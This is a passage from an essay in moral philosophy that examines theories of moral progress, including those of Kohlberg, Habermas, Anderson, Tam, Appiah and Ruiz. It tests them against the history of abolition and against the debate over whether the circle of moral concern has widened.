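The best-known attempt to measure protesters' reasoning avoids this problem, because it compares many people who faced the same choice. In the 1960s, students at Berkeley occupied the university's administration building in a dispute over political speech on campus. Norma Haan, Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block gave moral judgment interviews to more than two hundred students and published the results in 1968. Kohlberg reports the share at each stage who had joined the sit-in:

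| Stage | Joined the sit-in |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 60 per cent |
| 3 and 4 | 10 per cent |
| 5 | About 50 per cent |
| 6 | 80 per cent |

Stage 5 students split because their reasoning supported both sides. The university could argue that students had known the rules when they enrolled and were free to go elsewhere. Kohlberg thought the issue was clear to stage 6 students.

Stage 2 students were almost as likely to protest as those at stage 6, although they supposedly judged by their own needs. On an imaginary campus with 70 students at the conventional stages and 10 at each of stages 2, 5 and 6, these rates would produce 26 protesters, half of them at stage 4 or below. Taking part in the protest would therefore not show whether a student was acting on moral principle or disliked being told what to do. Noon cites the study as showing that activists' judgments were postconventional, which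 overlooks the stage 2 group.

Kohlberg said most stage 2 college students had reasoned conventionally at school, then rejected conventional morality while looking for values of their own. All the middle-class students he followed from this group later became principled adults. His account may describe student life accurately, but it means the students had moved back to an earlier stage, which his theory did not allow. The stricter scoring of 1983 would remove most people from the stage 5 and stage 6 groups, which make the study flattering to protesters.

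The figures also don't establish the direction of influence. A student who had spent a night defending the occupation to his friends would have had practice justifying civil disobedience before he was interviewed.

Kohlberg did not regard protest as proof of virtue. He doubted that a person at stage 6 would have approved of student sit-ins against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the Vietnam War, because the rules the protesters broke were not unjust. He also would not call a Black Power politician who used unjust means a teacher of justice. These moral judgments may be defensible, but they mean that Kohlberg decided which protests were principled partly by judging their causes and methods. A link between high stages and "principled" protest would therefore be no surprise.

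### From the classroom to the admissions list

Blatt and Kohlberg helped some children advance a stage through classroom discussions, some of which dealt with race. In research published in 1975, they worked with white middle-class and black lower-class children. In some of their stories, obeying the law conflicted with justice, under slavery or under the discriminatory laws of the modern South. The teacher first got students at stage 2 to argue with students at stage 3, and supported and clarified the stage 3 side. The stage 3 students then argued with stage 4 students about a new dilemma.

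Noon sees a parallel with King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which defends a "constructive, nonviolent tension" as necessary for growth. The comparison is a good one, but in Blatt and Kohlberg's classrooms a teacher chose the opponents and made sure that everyone heard the better argument. In Birmingham the protesters had to force the argument on people who did not want it, through marches and boycotts that cost those people money. Blatt and Kohlberg did not test how that kind of pressure affects reasoning. They also measured the children's moral stages, which may rise without any change in how the children treat one another.

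Kohlberg became dissatisfied with imaginary dilemmas. He helped set up "just community" programmes in racially integrated schools, where students debated and voted on the school's rules. At one tense meeting, black students asked the school to admit black applicants ahead of white ones. Kohlberg argued that a place on the waiting list gave white applicants no prior right to admission, and that a fair decision should favour the least advantaged. An overwhelming majority voted for the proposal.

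In this small case, people argued out a dispute and turned it into a rule, a process missing from most accounts of moral progress. Reasoning may well have mattered, but the black students raised the issue, Kohlberg lent it his prestige, and the school had already given students the power to decide. Some white students resented the result, so the vote did not mean that everyone agreed. Other schools rejected similar proposals.

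### Three portraits of the protester

Kohlberg's high opinion of civil rights protesters was unusual among psychologists at the time. Many treated good conduct as conformity to society's standards, which made a protester's deviance look like a defect. In 1968 two psychiatrists described a "protest psychosis", supposedly a form of schizophrenia, and doctors applied the idea disproportionately to black activists. King told psychologists who prized adjustment that people of good will should always be maladjusted to some things.

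Noon explains the disagreement with a distinction from the psychologist Peter Hegarty. One can treat the average person as the ideal and people far from the average as deviant, or place the ideal at one end of the range and treat the few people there as examples for the rest. Kohlberg's move to the second approach made protesters look exemplary, but it came from a philosophical decision about what counts as moral, which interviews could not have supplied.

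In the 1990s the psychologist Janie Ward, drawing on Gilligan's work and on the Black Power movement, argued that black Americans had responded to oppression by building communities of mutual aid, and that their activism expressed an ethic of care. On this view, the protesters differed morally from the white majority but did not rank above it on a common scale. Ward's account explains how a movement feeds people and keeps them together, which agreement on a principle of justice does not explain by itself.

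Haidt thinks King's "I Have a Dream" speech succeeded because its images made white Americans see and feel that segregation was unjust and un-American. He and Greg Lukianoff later attributed part of King's genius to his appeals to the morals and identity that Americans shared. On this account, King reminded the majority of values it already held, whereas Kohlberg thought King was confronting a majority at the conventional level with a principle it had not yet reached.

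Both descriptions fit some of what King wrote. His letter from jail argues at length about when a law is unjust, while the speech relies more on imagery and rhythm. Kohlberg and Haidt are also partly explaining different things. King could have worked out his position from principles and then moved his listeners by other means, in which case his reasoning changed their views indirectly. Testing this would require evidence about the listeners, which neither Kohlberg's examples nor Haidt's provide.

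Noon then accuses Haidt of treating other black protesters as mentally ill and so reviving the protest psychosis. In the passages he quotes, Lukianoff and Haidt write that students reacting to real problems often think in ways that make those problems seem more threatening, and they describe the protesters as sharing a "consensual hallucination". This is dismissive, but it criticizes how students think and falls well short of diagnosing black activists. Noon is more convincing when he shows that a psychologist's idea of a healthy society affects his idea of a healthy protester. Kohlberg accepted conflict for the sake of justice, while Haidt hoped moral psychology would help people get along.

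### Habermas: can a society learn?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) applied Kohlberg's stages to societies as well as to individuals. He argued in a 1976 book that moral and legal ideas have their own order of development. He was replying to Marxists, who had generally held that changes in production determine changes in law and morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry describes his social stages as the institutional counterparts of Kohlberg's individual ones.

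Each stage allows different kinds of reasons to justify power. A kingdom might defend a law by citing the king's authority or ancient custom. A constitutional state has to defend it with principles that citizens could accept, and citizens can use those same principles to criticise the state. A slave in a kingdom could appeal to the mercy of his master or the king, while his supporters in a constitutional state could argue that slavery violated the state's professed principles, as abolitionists did by citing the Declaration of Independence.

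Habermas distinguished the order of the stages, which he called developmental logic, from the forces that move a society along them, which he called developmental dynamics. In this order, constitutional rights build on an earlier idea of law, much as algebra builds on arithmetic, but the order does not determine whether or when a society will reach them. Habermas proposed that a society moves along the stages when it runs into a problem its institutions cannot solve and draws on moral ideas that some of its members have already developed. He considered it a form of learning when the society builds those ideas into its institutions.

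This distinction makes the theory harder to refute by pointing to delays and reversals, but it also leaves most of the explanation of abolition to the dynamics. Even if the order of the stages is correct, it doesn't explain why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 or why Brazil abolished slavery in 1888.

### A society is not a large child

The most searching criticism came from Habermas's own circle. *The Ontogenetic Fallacy* (Strydom 1992) brings the objections together. Ontogenesis is the development of an individual, and the fallacy is to assume that a society develops in the same way. Axel Honneth and Hans Joas had argued in 1980 that Habermas projected a child's way of learning onto history. A child who meets a problem that his old reasoning cannot solve moves on to a new stage of reasoning. Habermas treated a society as if it were a single learner responding to a threat.

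Honneth and Joas answered that moral learning usually happens in social movements. People who suffer repression learn by experiencing and opposing it together, whether or not the repression threatens the society's survival. They noticed that Habermas had to turn to such movements whenever he needed a historical example of moral learning, even though his theory gave them little role. Another critic, Johann Arnason, complained that the theory allowed movements only to transmit or speed up a development whose direction was already fixed.

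It makes little sense to ask what moral stage Virginia had reached in 1790, because planters, Quakers and enslaved people lived there under the same laws and judged them very differently. Enslaved Virginians already knew that slavery wronged them, so a theorist who says that "society" later discovered this is mostly describing the people who had been able to ignore it.

Günter Frankenberg and Ulrich Rödel found a more practical problem when they tried to trace the stages in legal history, as part of a research project directed by Habermas. They examined doctrines of British common law and the development of free political speech in the United States since colonial times. In 1981 they reported that the stage model had failed empirically because the material did not fit the sequence. They also objected to its implication that people in the past were like children, unable to understand arguments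 that modern people find obvious. Their evidence concerns speech rather than slavery, but it carries considerable weight because they had started out expecting the model to work.

Klaus Eder, who had helped Habermas develop the theory, also changed his mind. He traced modern ideas of equality to the associations that spread in Europe from the eighteenth century, where people practised treating one another as equals. Habermas, summarising Eder's argument, mentions Masonic lodges, secret societies, reading circles and, later, the early workers' associations. On this view, people learned equality partly by running meetings, before philosophers or lawyers had finished justifying it.

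In 1981 Habermas said that describing moral advances in terms of social movements was the major task still to be done. By the mid-1980s he had accepted Eder's point about associations and begun to write of collective learning as distinct from individual development. In 1987 he wrote that it would be false to treat group identities as "ego-identities writ large". Strydom interprets these changes as Habermas gradually withdrawing the comparison between societies and growing persons, though Habermas did not explain what they meant for the theory as a whole.

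He could still maintain that some moral ideas depend on earlier ones and that societies seldom forget them completely, but he could no longer take the order of the stages from research on children. He would have to establish it from the history of the groups that learned these ideas. For abolition, those groups are the committees, congregations and communities of enslaved people who argued for it.

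## The rival view: power, group identity and protest

Singer, Hunt and Kohlberg disagree about what changes in a person's mind, but each expects that change to help bring about reform. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that reflection alone will do much when the person profits from the wrong. She thinks people who can force others to obey them are poor judges of whether doing so is right. In her view, they learn more from resistance and from seeing how people live under different rules than from further reflection.

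In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam sets out Anderson's case in detail before criticising it. Anderson takes from John Dewey the idea that people struggle to distinguish what they want from what is right. This is harder still for someone who can enforce his demands and never has to answer for them. He tends to bend the facts or the principle in ways that lighten his duty, usually without noticing, and a privileged class can do the same together.

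One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, an opponent of slavery who accepted that it violated universal human rights yet wanted to end it over several decades. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that the masters who had tyrannised these people could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted equal rights for women without delay, and she infers that he was biased about Africans.

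Condorcet could have answered that women were unlikely to turn violent, so the contrast alone doesn't prove bias. But he had invented his forecast about freed slaves, and he lived far from anyone who could have corrected it. He had reached the kind of principle that Singer hopes people will reach, yet he supported only gradual emancipation.

### A proslavery reply to the Golden Rule

Anderson's account of the United States relies largely on what slavery's defenders wrote. Abolitionists appealed to the equality of all people before God and to the Golden Rule, and asked slaveholders to imagine themselves enslaved. In a 2015 address, she argued that these appeals settled very little, because slaveholders accepted the principles but disputed how they applied.

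Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, shows how this worked. According to Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery*, he wrote to the state's governor after the authorities discovered an alleged plot by enslaved people in and around Charleston in 1822. He wanted to assure white Carolinians that Baptists firmly supported slavery, even though they preached to slaves. In *Exposition of The Views of the Baptists, Relative to the Coloured Population*, Furman acknowledges that his opponents considered the Golden Rule an unanswerable argument against slavery, and he replies to that argument.

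Furman says that a person's wishes count under the Golden Rule only if they respect "justice, propriety and the general good". This is reasonable, since a judge who would want to go free if he were the prisoner isn't obliged to release every prisoner. Furman then argues that the Bible permits slavery, because the Israelites bought slaves and the apostles told Christian masters to be just without telling them to free anyone. He concludes that a master owes a slave only what he could consistently wish for himself if he were a slave and had to remain one, which includes food and mild treatment but not freedom.

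The second half of the argument assumes that slavery is lawful, which is the point in dispute. An abolitionist could not refute that assumption from the Golden Rule alone. He would have had to argue about scripture or the general good, and Furman had answers there too. Furman thought that humane slavery gave enslaved people a "tolerable happiness", at least equal to that of the free poor in other countries, and that emancipation would make the enslaved worse off. Another defender of slavery, quoted in Adventist Review, could not see how loving his neighbour obliged him to inflict "a ruinous injury", by which he meant immediate freedom. Both men had considered what they owed to someone in the slave's position and still defended slavery.

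These replies show that accepting the Golden Rule did not by itself lead people to reject slavery. They are weaker evidence that power caused the bad reasoning. A better test would compare Furman with people who shared his theology but owned no slaves. *We Are Them* (2019) credits another minister, Jonathan Edwards Jr., with the first thorough use of the Golden Rule against slavery, in a sermon to Connecticut's antislavery society. Few families in Connecticut owned slaves, so the contrast with South Carolina is what Anderson would predict, but two clergymen are a very small sample.

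### How contention is supposed to teach

Anderson's first remedy is contention, which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes, escape and revolt. People who engage in it reject a rule, say why, and interfere with how the rule normally works. She thinks contention helps in two ways.

Contention puts pressure on people who would otherwise ignore criticism. Anderson told the Prindle Institute that white southerners were happy to talk about segregation forever as long as nothing came of it. Boycotts and blocked streets made it harder for them to talk and do nothing. Television then showed northerners how violently the authorities responded. Northern businesses that owned southern department stores pressed the stores to desegregate because they were making their owners look bad.

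Resistance by slaves also provides evidence about whether slavery was just. Defenders of slavery repeatedly claimed that slaves were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North. Anderson replies that a steady stream of people escaped northwards, while no stream of free workers went south seeking masters. This evidence matters especially to her because she is a contractualist, someone who thinks the right rules are those that everyone could agree to live by. A slave who ran away, broke his tools or roasted his owner's pig was showing that he did not accept the rules.

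Resistance also corrected the views of some opponents of slavery. As Tam reports, white abolitionists tended to dwell on cruelty and thought they owed slaves sympathy and protection, while black abolitionists demanded full legal and political rights. Former slaves who served as soldiers made it harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom. In terms of moral progress, white campaigners were ready for inclusive progress, but black campaigners insisted on egalitarian progress as well.

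The argument from evidence is the better of the two. Pressure can change what people do without changing what they believe. Anderson mentions that unrest in the French Caribbean led the authorities to give slaves Saturday afternoons off and a right to complain formally about abuse. An official might have granted both just to keep the peace, without learning anything about justice. A concession that rests only on force also lasts only as long as the force does. The London Review of Books reports that rebels in Saint-Domingue had compelled France to abolish slavery throughout its colonies by 1794, and that Napoleon later reversed this.

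Contention does not always serve a good cause. When an interviewer remarked that the National Rifle Association now uses the abolitionists' methods, Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, agreed that social movements are not inherently progressive. She suggested asking whether a movement counteracts the biases of the powerful. The question is sensible, but members of most movements believe they are doing this, so an observer still has to decide who is dominating whom.

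### Freedom as an experiment

Anderson's second remedy is "experiments in living". Like Dewey, she thinks people can test a moral principle by living under it and seeing whether everyone affected can accept the results. The end of slavery provided unusually large tests. In the abstract of her lecture *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) notes that all post-slavery societies, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, experimented with systems of free labour.

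The British colonies ended slavery in different ways, which allows a rough comparison. Most introduced apprenticeship in 1834. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, explains that the government meant apprenticeship to turn enslaved workers into wage labourers over four to six years, depending on their occupation. It paid Jamaica's planters £6 million in compensation and transferred their power to punish workers to special magistrates. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everybody at once. According to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*, this succeeded in Antigua, whereas in Jamaica the former slaves longed for full freedom and the planters resented the magistrates.

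Antigua did not have the mobs Condorcet had feared, and American abolitionists made good use of that. In 1862, during the Civil War, Child's *The Right Way the Safe Way* devoted a chapter to Antigua's "immediate, unconditional emancipation" and presented the British West Indies as proof that freedom was safe.

Opponents of emancipation concluded from the same islands that it had failed. The Continental Monthly reported in 1863 that they constantly lamented the state of Jamaica, once a splendid possession and now "almost a wilderness". Some admitted that freedom might work on small, crowded islands, where labourers could not get land of their own and so had to go on working for the planters. This is a serious objection to the comparison, because Jamaica differed from Antigua in its supply of land as well as in its use of apprenticeship.

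The two sides also disagreed about what would count as success. Planters wanted to know whether free people would keep producing sugar, and many abolitionists asked much the same thing. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) finds that when British abolitionists hoped freed people would become "peasants", they meant plantation labourers, not farmers with their own land. Mainstream campaigners had even adopted the slaveholders' belief that white people needed to manage free black workers.

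Freed people worked shorter hours so they could spend more time with their families and recover from injuries, and they grew food for themselves instead of sugar for export. White observers put the shorter hours down to laziness. Yet many of these observers admired men who were their own bosses, and Anderson thinks only bias kept them from seeing that freed people wanted the same independence. Svabek, in a dissertation on African American political thought, finds a similar aim in the United States, where freed people sought land for privacy, self-reliance and the chance to build communities.

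The experiment could therefore look like a failure in a plantation's accounts while the people who had left the plantation thought it was going well. Anderson responds that everyone affected must help interpret the results, and she thinks freed people's disputes over the terms of their labour helped shape what others understood by freedom. Including everyone improves the experiment, but it means that the facts cannot settle the moral question until people agree whose satisfaction counts, and Furman would not have let the slaves decide.

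Another problem is that Antigua's experiment began after Parliament had voted for abolition, so it can't help explain that vote. It could have influenced later decisions elsewhere, and writers like Child hoped it would. But to show that it did, a historian would need to find Americans who changed their minds because of the West Indies, and by 1862 the Civil War was giving them other reasons to do so.

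### Tam: an appeal to Britons as Britons

Anderson also applies her theory to Britain, but Tam disagrees with her there. Her favourite British example is John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the slave trade, and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it. Tam replies that some historians think Newton had privately changed his mind before the campaign began in 1787. If so, his 1788 pamphlet might show only that he had found the courage to speak.

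Tam's larger objection is that the British campaign does not match Anderson's description. Anderson wants the oppressed to confront the powerful directly, as equals, but most of the people who signed petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons speaking on behalf of slaves. The Sons of Africa, a group of black abolitionists that included Equiano, were a small minority. Enslaved people had also rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone cannot explain a breakthrough between 1787 and 1807.

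Tam also denies that the British public needed moral instruction. She thinks Britons largely knew that slavery was wrong and put up with it because of a social norm. She relies on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who thinks a norm exists when members of a group jointly commit to it. Each member then feels that he owes it to the others to comply. Someone who wears black to a funeral usually does so because he thinks this is what people like him do, not because he has weighed the consequences of wearing red. Tam calls such considerations "We"-reasons and thinks they can override both conscience and self-interest.

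Her best illustration comes from the segregated United States, where many restaurants and hotels turned black customers away although their owners had no moral objection to serving them and would have made more money by doing so. Other white people expected them to refuse and would have seen an owner who served black customers as disloyal. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act, which freed them from that expectation. Neither Singer's theory nor a simple theory of selfish bias predicts this behavior.

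According to Tam, eighteenth-century Britons similarly supported the slave trade because they took pride in their country's commerce, empire and respect for property. Quakers had long objected, but on religious grounds and as a sect that few others wished to join. The campaigners of 1787 instead spoke as patriots. Granville Sharp called slavery "a national sin", and the poet Hannah More wrote that it insulted the empire. The campaigners described the planters as "colonials", almost as foreigners. Both sides said they were defending British freedom, by which the planters meant freedom to trade and the abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power.

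The abolitionists could cite a court case for their interpretation. In 1772 Lord Mansfield ruled in favour of an enslaved man whose owner wanted to ship him out of England. The ruling was narrow, but much of the public took it to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption foreign to English law. A Briton could now oppose the slave trade without feeling he was turning against his country.

Tam is convincing about how abolitionists addressed the public, but less so about what the public already believed. As evidence that the whole nation had accepted slavery, she quotes the Scottish writer Robert Bisset, who recalled in 1805 that "no opponent of arbitrary power ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". If he was right, many Britons had not known that slavery was wrong, so they did have something moral to learn. Patriotic poems also show only what campaigners thought would persuade people.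 A woman who gave up sugar might have been moved by the description of the slave ship rather than the verses about Britannia.

### Appiah and the uses of honour

Appiah had made a related argument in *The Honor Code* (2010). According to The New York Review of Books, he attributes the fairly rapid end of duelling in Britain, of footbinding in China, and of the British slave trade and slavery to a sudden change in what people thought honourable. He wants reformers to use honour in the same way today, for example against the "honour killing" of women in Pakistan.

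Footbinding is the clearest example of the mechanism. Tam, drawing on Appiah, notes that many parents knew binding was cruel and that the law forbade it. They continued because small feet were a mark of chastity and good family, and a daughter without them might not find a husband. Around 1900, reformers gave parents a reason to be ashamed by arguing that the practice made China look ridiculous to the rest of the world. They also made it safer to stop by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

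Appiah explains British working people's opposition to slavery as a defence of their own honour. They lived by manual labour, which slavery treated as fit only for people without honour. On this account, a Sheffield cutler could resent slavery as an insult to himself without feeling much for Africans. That would help to explain why people with no vote and little money signed petitions, though it also suggests that their moral circles may not have grown much.

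Tam and Appiah differ over what honour is. Appiah treats it mainly as a motive to act on what one already believes. Tam thinks group membership gives people genuine reasons, and she doubts that morality must always outrank them. Historians would have trouble telling these views apart, since under both a Briton signs an abolition petition because he is ashamed of his country.

### Safety, inequality and institutions

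Buchanan and Powell look for earlier causes, in the conditions that allow people to care about outsiders. They think humans evolved to respond flexibly to their surroundings. Where strangers are likely to bring violence or disease, or to compete for scarce food, people develop a morality that favours their own group. Where those dangers recede, a more inclusive morality can spread. Some water fleas develop similarly, growing a protective helmet only when the water contains traces of a predator. On this view, peace, public health and prosperity help make moral progress possible, and people can lose it again if they feel threatened.

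Buchanan and Powell also accept Anderson's point about power, and add an example from Alexis de Tocqueville. He quoted a French noblewoman's letter to her daughter, which begins with a grandmother's affection. She then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged others, and calls the punishments a fine example to people who throw stones into their governors' gardens. The victims were her neighbours, so distance does not explain her lack of sympathy. This is awkward for Hunt, because a woman who wrote so well about feelings had plenty of empathy but did not extend it to peasants.

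Inequality also produces evidence that seems to justify it. If a society keeps black people or women out of school and confines them to menial work, they have little chance to display the abilities that others say they lack, so observers see what they expect to see. Buchanan and Powell conclude that a society may have to reduce an injustice somewhat before most of its members can recognise it as one. This doesn't explain how the first reduction comes about, unless people like Equiano can bring it about by displaying their abilities despite the obstacles.

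Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, considers changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions the main cause of moral progress. She argues against the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who gives more credit to individuals with new moral insights. But Hermann also thinks that beliefs and institutions change together. A child born in Antigua in 1840 would have grown up among free workers and found it harder than her parents had to imagine slavery as natural. The law would have shaped her beliefs, which would then have helped keep the law in place. Most lasting reforms probably work this way, but the claim is difficult to test because almost any order of events would fit it.

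### The five questions again

These accounts explain what triggers moral change better than Singer's or Kohlberg's do, because each identifies a cause outside the mind, whether resistance, a new appeal to honour, or greater safety. They also explain more about how private change becomes law. A boycott or petition pressures legislators. It also shows participants that others share their view, which matters a great deal if Tam is right about norms.

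Tam and Appiah are fairly specific about what happens in a person's mind, and Anderson is less so. She says that resistance makes the powerful reason seriously, but someone who gives way under pressure may have reconsidered or merely surrendered. None of the accounts measures how many people changed their beliefs. They do have a practical advantage, because petitions and boycotts leave records and private reflection usually doesn't. The number of signatures on a petition is evidence of contention even if we don't know what the signers were thinking.

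Timing is nearly as hard for these theories to explain as it is for Singer's. Enslaved people had always resisted, and nations have always cared about their honour. Tam raises this problem against Anderson, but she must also explain why Britons became willing to redefine their honour in the 1780s and not fifty years earlier. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, points to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Safety changes too slowly to account for a particular decade, and Britain was at war with France for most of the fourteen years before it abolished the slave trade.

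### What protest needs from argument

Critics usually object that Anderson draws a general lesson from very few cases, most of them successful. In her 2015 address, she said that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires, and that the oppressed must take part in the struggle themselves. But many Quakers freed their slaves while they could still legally keep them. The victims' own resistance also cannot be the only source of moral progress, because Parliament passed an act against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and children did not lead the campaigns against child labour.

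Anderson could limit her claim to adults who can speak for themselves, or say that reformers contended on behalf of the others. Both replies are reasonable, but the second brings her theory much closer to the one she criticises, since it lets privileged people discover a wrong by thinking about it. A fair test would also have to include the many revolts that slave owners crushed without reconsidering their views on slavery.

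Singer and Kohlberg can add that protest communicates nothing unless its audience recognises the claim behind it. A runaway's escape is evidence against slavery only for someone who thinks that a slave's consent matters. Furman, for example, thought that a slave who claimed freedom as a right was acting unjustly, and that one who tried to win it by force or fraud was wicked. The British campaign asked, "Am I not a man and a brother?", which appeals to the kind of consistency Singer describes. Anderson can accept this, since her definition of contention includes explaining why a rule is unjust. Tam says that without the moral case against slavery, Britons might have had no reason to reconsider their honour.

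The views can therefore be combined. Enslaved people showed by their resistance that they rejected slavery, a few writers turned this into an argument, and campaigners presented it to the public as a matter of British honour. Reasoning would then have influenced most supporters of abolition indirectly. Kohlberg could even have predicted the appeal to patriotism, because if most adults reason at the conventional stages, they should respond better to an appeal to their country's good name than to a universal principle.

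They still conflict over what sort of reason this is. Singer thinks that "because we are British" carries no more moral weight than "because it benefits me", so a campaign that wins the vote by relying on it hasn't corrected the mistake. Tam thinks that people can't live without such loyalties and that reformers should work through them. She and Anderson also disagree about who has to speak. On Tam's account, only members of a group have the standing to change its norms, which would leave Africans unable to tell Britons what British honour required. Equiano is a difficult case for her because he wrote that life at sea had made him "almost an Englishman", at least in courage, and British readers bought his book in large numbers.

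Anderson's theory also conflicts with Buchanan and Powell's. She expects disruption to make the powerful listen, while they expect people who feel threatened to unite in defense of their own group. South Carolina in the early 1820s partly supports both theories. The alleged plot in Charleston led Furman to say that the state should restrain cruel masters, but he said it in a pamphlet defending slavery.

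## Whether the circle of moral concern has widened

Both families of explanation assume that people changed whom they cared about or how they treated others. This is hard to dispute for slavery. Singer makes the much broader claim that moral thought has been moving towards concern for everyone since ancient times. If some beings gained moral standing while others lost it, there may be no general trend, only changes with separate causes. A general mechanism such as reasoning would then have less to explain.

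### Gods, ancestors and the dead

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people see a widening circle because they count the beings that gained moral standing and forget those that lost it. Ancient Greek states took the wishes of gods seriously. In Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the man's city has neglected him, and the city makes amends. Modern governments don't try to satisfy gods in this way, even where most citizens are religious. Snakes and other sacred animals lost their protection when people stopped associating them with gods.

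The dead also receive much less moral concern than they once did. Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, chiefly so that its members would pray for his soul. He paid for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. In *The God Delusion*, Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, reports that one chaplain remains and that Wykeham gets two prayers a year. Few people today can name their great-grandparents, and fewer still make offerings to them.

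Such losses are easy to overlook, because people who stop counting a being usually stop thinking that it could deserve moral concern. An atheist, for example, doesn't feel that anyone has wronged the god Pan. Gwern thinks supporters of the expanding circle theory therefore assume their conclusion, since they call every widening progress and define whatever they exclude as not deserving concern.

The obvious reply is that Pan does not exist. C. S. Lewis said something similar: people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which is an advance in knowledge but not in mercy. But if a change in factual belief does not count as a narrowing of concern, it should not count as a widening either. A planter who frees his slaves after learning that Africans suffer as he does has also corrected a factual mistake, and in Kumar and Campbell's theory moral change typically starts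 with such corrections.

The reply also fails for beings whose existence nobody doubts. Wykeham was real and stated his wishes clearly. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead have interests, but prisoners certainly do. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008, and asks whether modern imprisonment is much better than the measured torture of earlier centuries. Such abuse shows how little some people count now, but it doesn't show that they count for less than in 1750, when British courts hanged thieves.

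Moral concern for infants and fetuses has not followed a simple trend. Rome's early law code, the Twelve Tables, ordered fathers to kill deformed newborn sons, but nearly everyone now condemns infanticide. Attitudes to abortion have shifted in both directions, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights disagree about which direction widens the circle.

*The moral circle is not a circle* argues that factory farming, which seems to be the clearest modern case of the moral circle shrinking, probably isn't one, because farmed animals were already well outside most people's concern. New techniques let farmers do far more harm to animals that people had never given much moral weight. The amount of suffering a society inflicts is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its moral circle has shrunk.

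### When a narrower circle is an improvement

Sauer defends long-run moral progress but agrees that the circle contracts as well as expands. *Moral Teleology* argues that many contractions are welcome. For example, Germany's 1919 constitution stripped aristocrats of their privileges, and courts no longer put pigs on trial. Another example is a former church in the Mosel valley where Sauer spent a weekend with friends and their children. He doubts that people enjoyed the building as much when priests used it to frighten peasants.

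Widening the circle can also be a mistake. Many people doubt that corporations should count as persons. Sauer has reservations about New Zealand's 2017 decision to make the Whanganui River a legal person, though he thinks it fittingly recognised the river's importance to the local Māori. The image of a circle is not enough to decide which changes are improvements, because that requires moral reasons.

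His claim that people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason is less convincing. He anticipates the example of persecuted minorities, and answers that persecutors usually portray their victims as vicious or disgusting, which is different from treating them as morally neutral. That is often true, but the victims still lose the protection that moral status gave them.

### Who counts, and how much

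The philosopher Rafael Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, distinguishes the width of moral concern from its depth, which the image of a circle conflates. Width is the range of beings that have any moral standing, and depth is how much weight their interests get. Singer's ideal is shaped like a cylinder, because like interests get the same weight for every being inside it. Most people's morality looks more like a cone, in which everybody may count, but strangers count less than family, and animals less still. Ruiz adds that people sometimes give others negative weight and treat their destruction as good, as with enemy soldiers or a plague of insects. Sauer's vilified minorities would fit this description.

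Suppose two societies both give some standing to citizens, foreigners, enslaved workers and farm animals, but weight their interests differently (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1 | 1 |
| Foreigners | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Enslaved workers | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Farm animals | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Suppose two societies each have 1,000 citizens who gain one unit of welfare apiece from cheap sugar, and 100 enslaved workers who lose 50 units apiece by producing it. The gain is 1,000 units and the unweighted loss is 5,000. Both societies count the workers' loss, so their moral circles are equally wide, but they give it different weights. Society A multiplies the loss by 0.6, gets 3,000 and abolishes slavery. Society B multiplies it by 0.05, gets 250 and keeps slavery.

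Slavery stops looking worthwhile once the weight given to the workers' welfare passes 0.2. Society B could triple that weight to 0.15 without changing any law, and a further small rise would then bring abolition. A historian who looked only at the laws would see a sudden change, even though concern had been growing for generations. No real society decides by adding up welfare like this, and slave owners usually had more say than other citizens, but concern could still build up unseen in the same way.

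Width and depth can also move in opposite directions. If Society B began to give fish a weight of 0.01 and cut the weight of foreigners from 0.4 to 0.2, its circle would be wider, but foreigners would count half as much as before.

Ruiz thinks depth describes much of the historical record better than width. Most societies gave women some moral standing, so women's progress mostly consisted of their interests coming to count for more. He concludes that defenders of the expanding circle face a dilemma. If expansion means admitting excluded beings, it leaves out much moral progress, including the end of bans on interracial relationships. If it covers every improvement, it is just another name for moral progress and cannot explain it.

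### Three reversals

The history of slavery and its aftermath includes at least three large reversals. The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded about 28,000 slaves in England, roughly a tenth of the people it listed. By about 1200 slavery had nearly disappeared there, although serfdom remained. In 1571 a court in Bordeaux freed a group of Africans whom a merchant had tried to sell, ruling that France allowed no slaves. Yet during the next century English and French colonists built societies around slavery in the Caribbean and North America. Between the early sixteenth century and the 1860s, slave ships from Europe and the Americas carried off about 12.5 million Africans.

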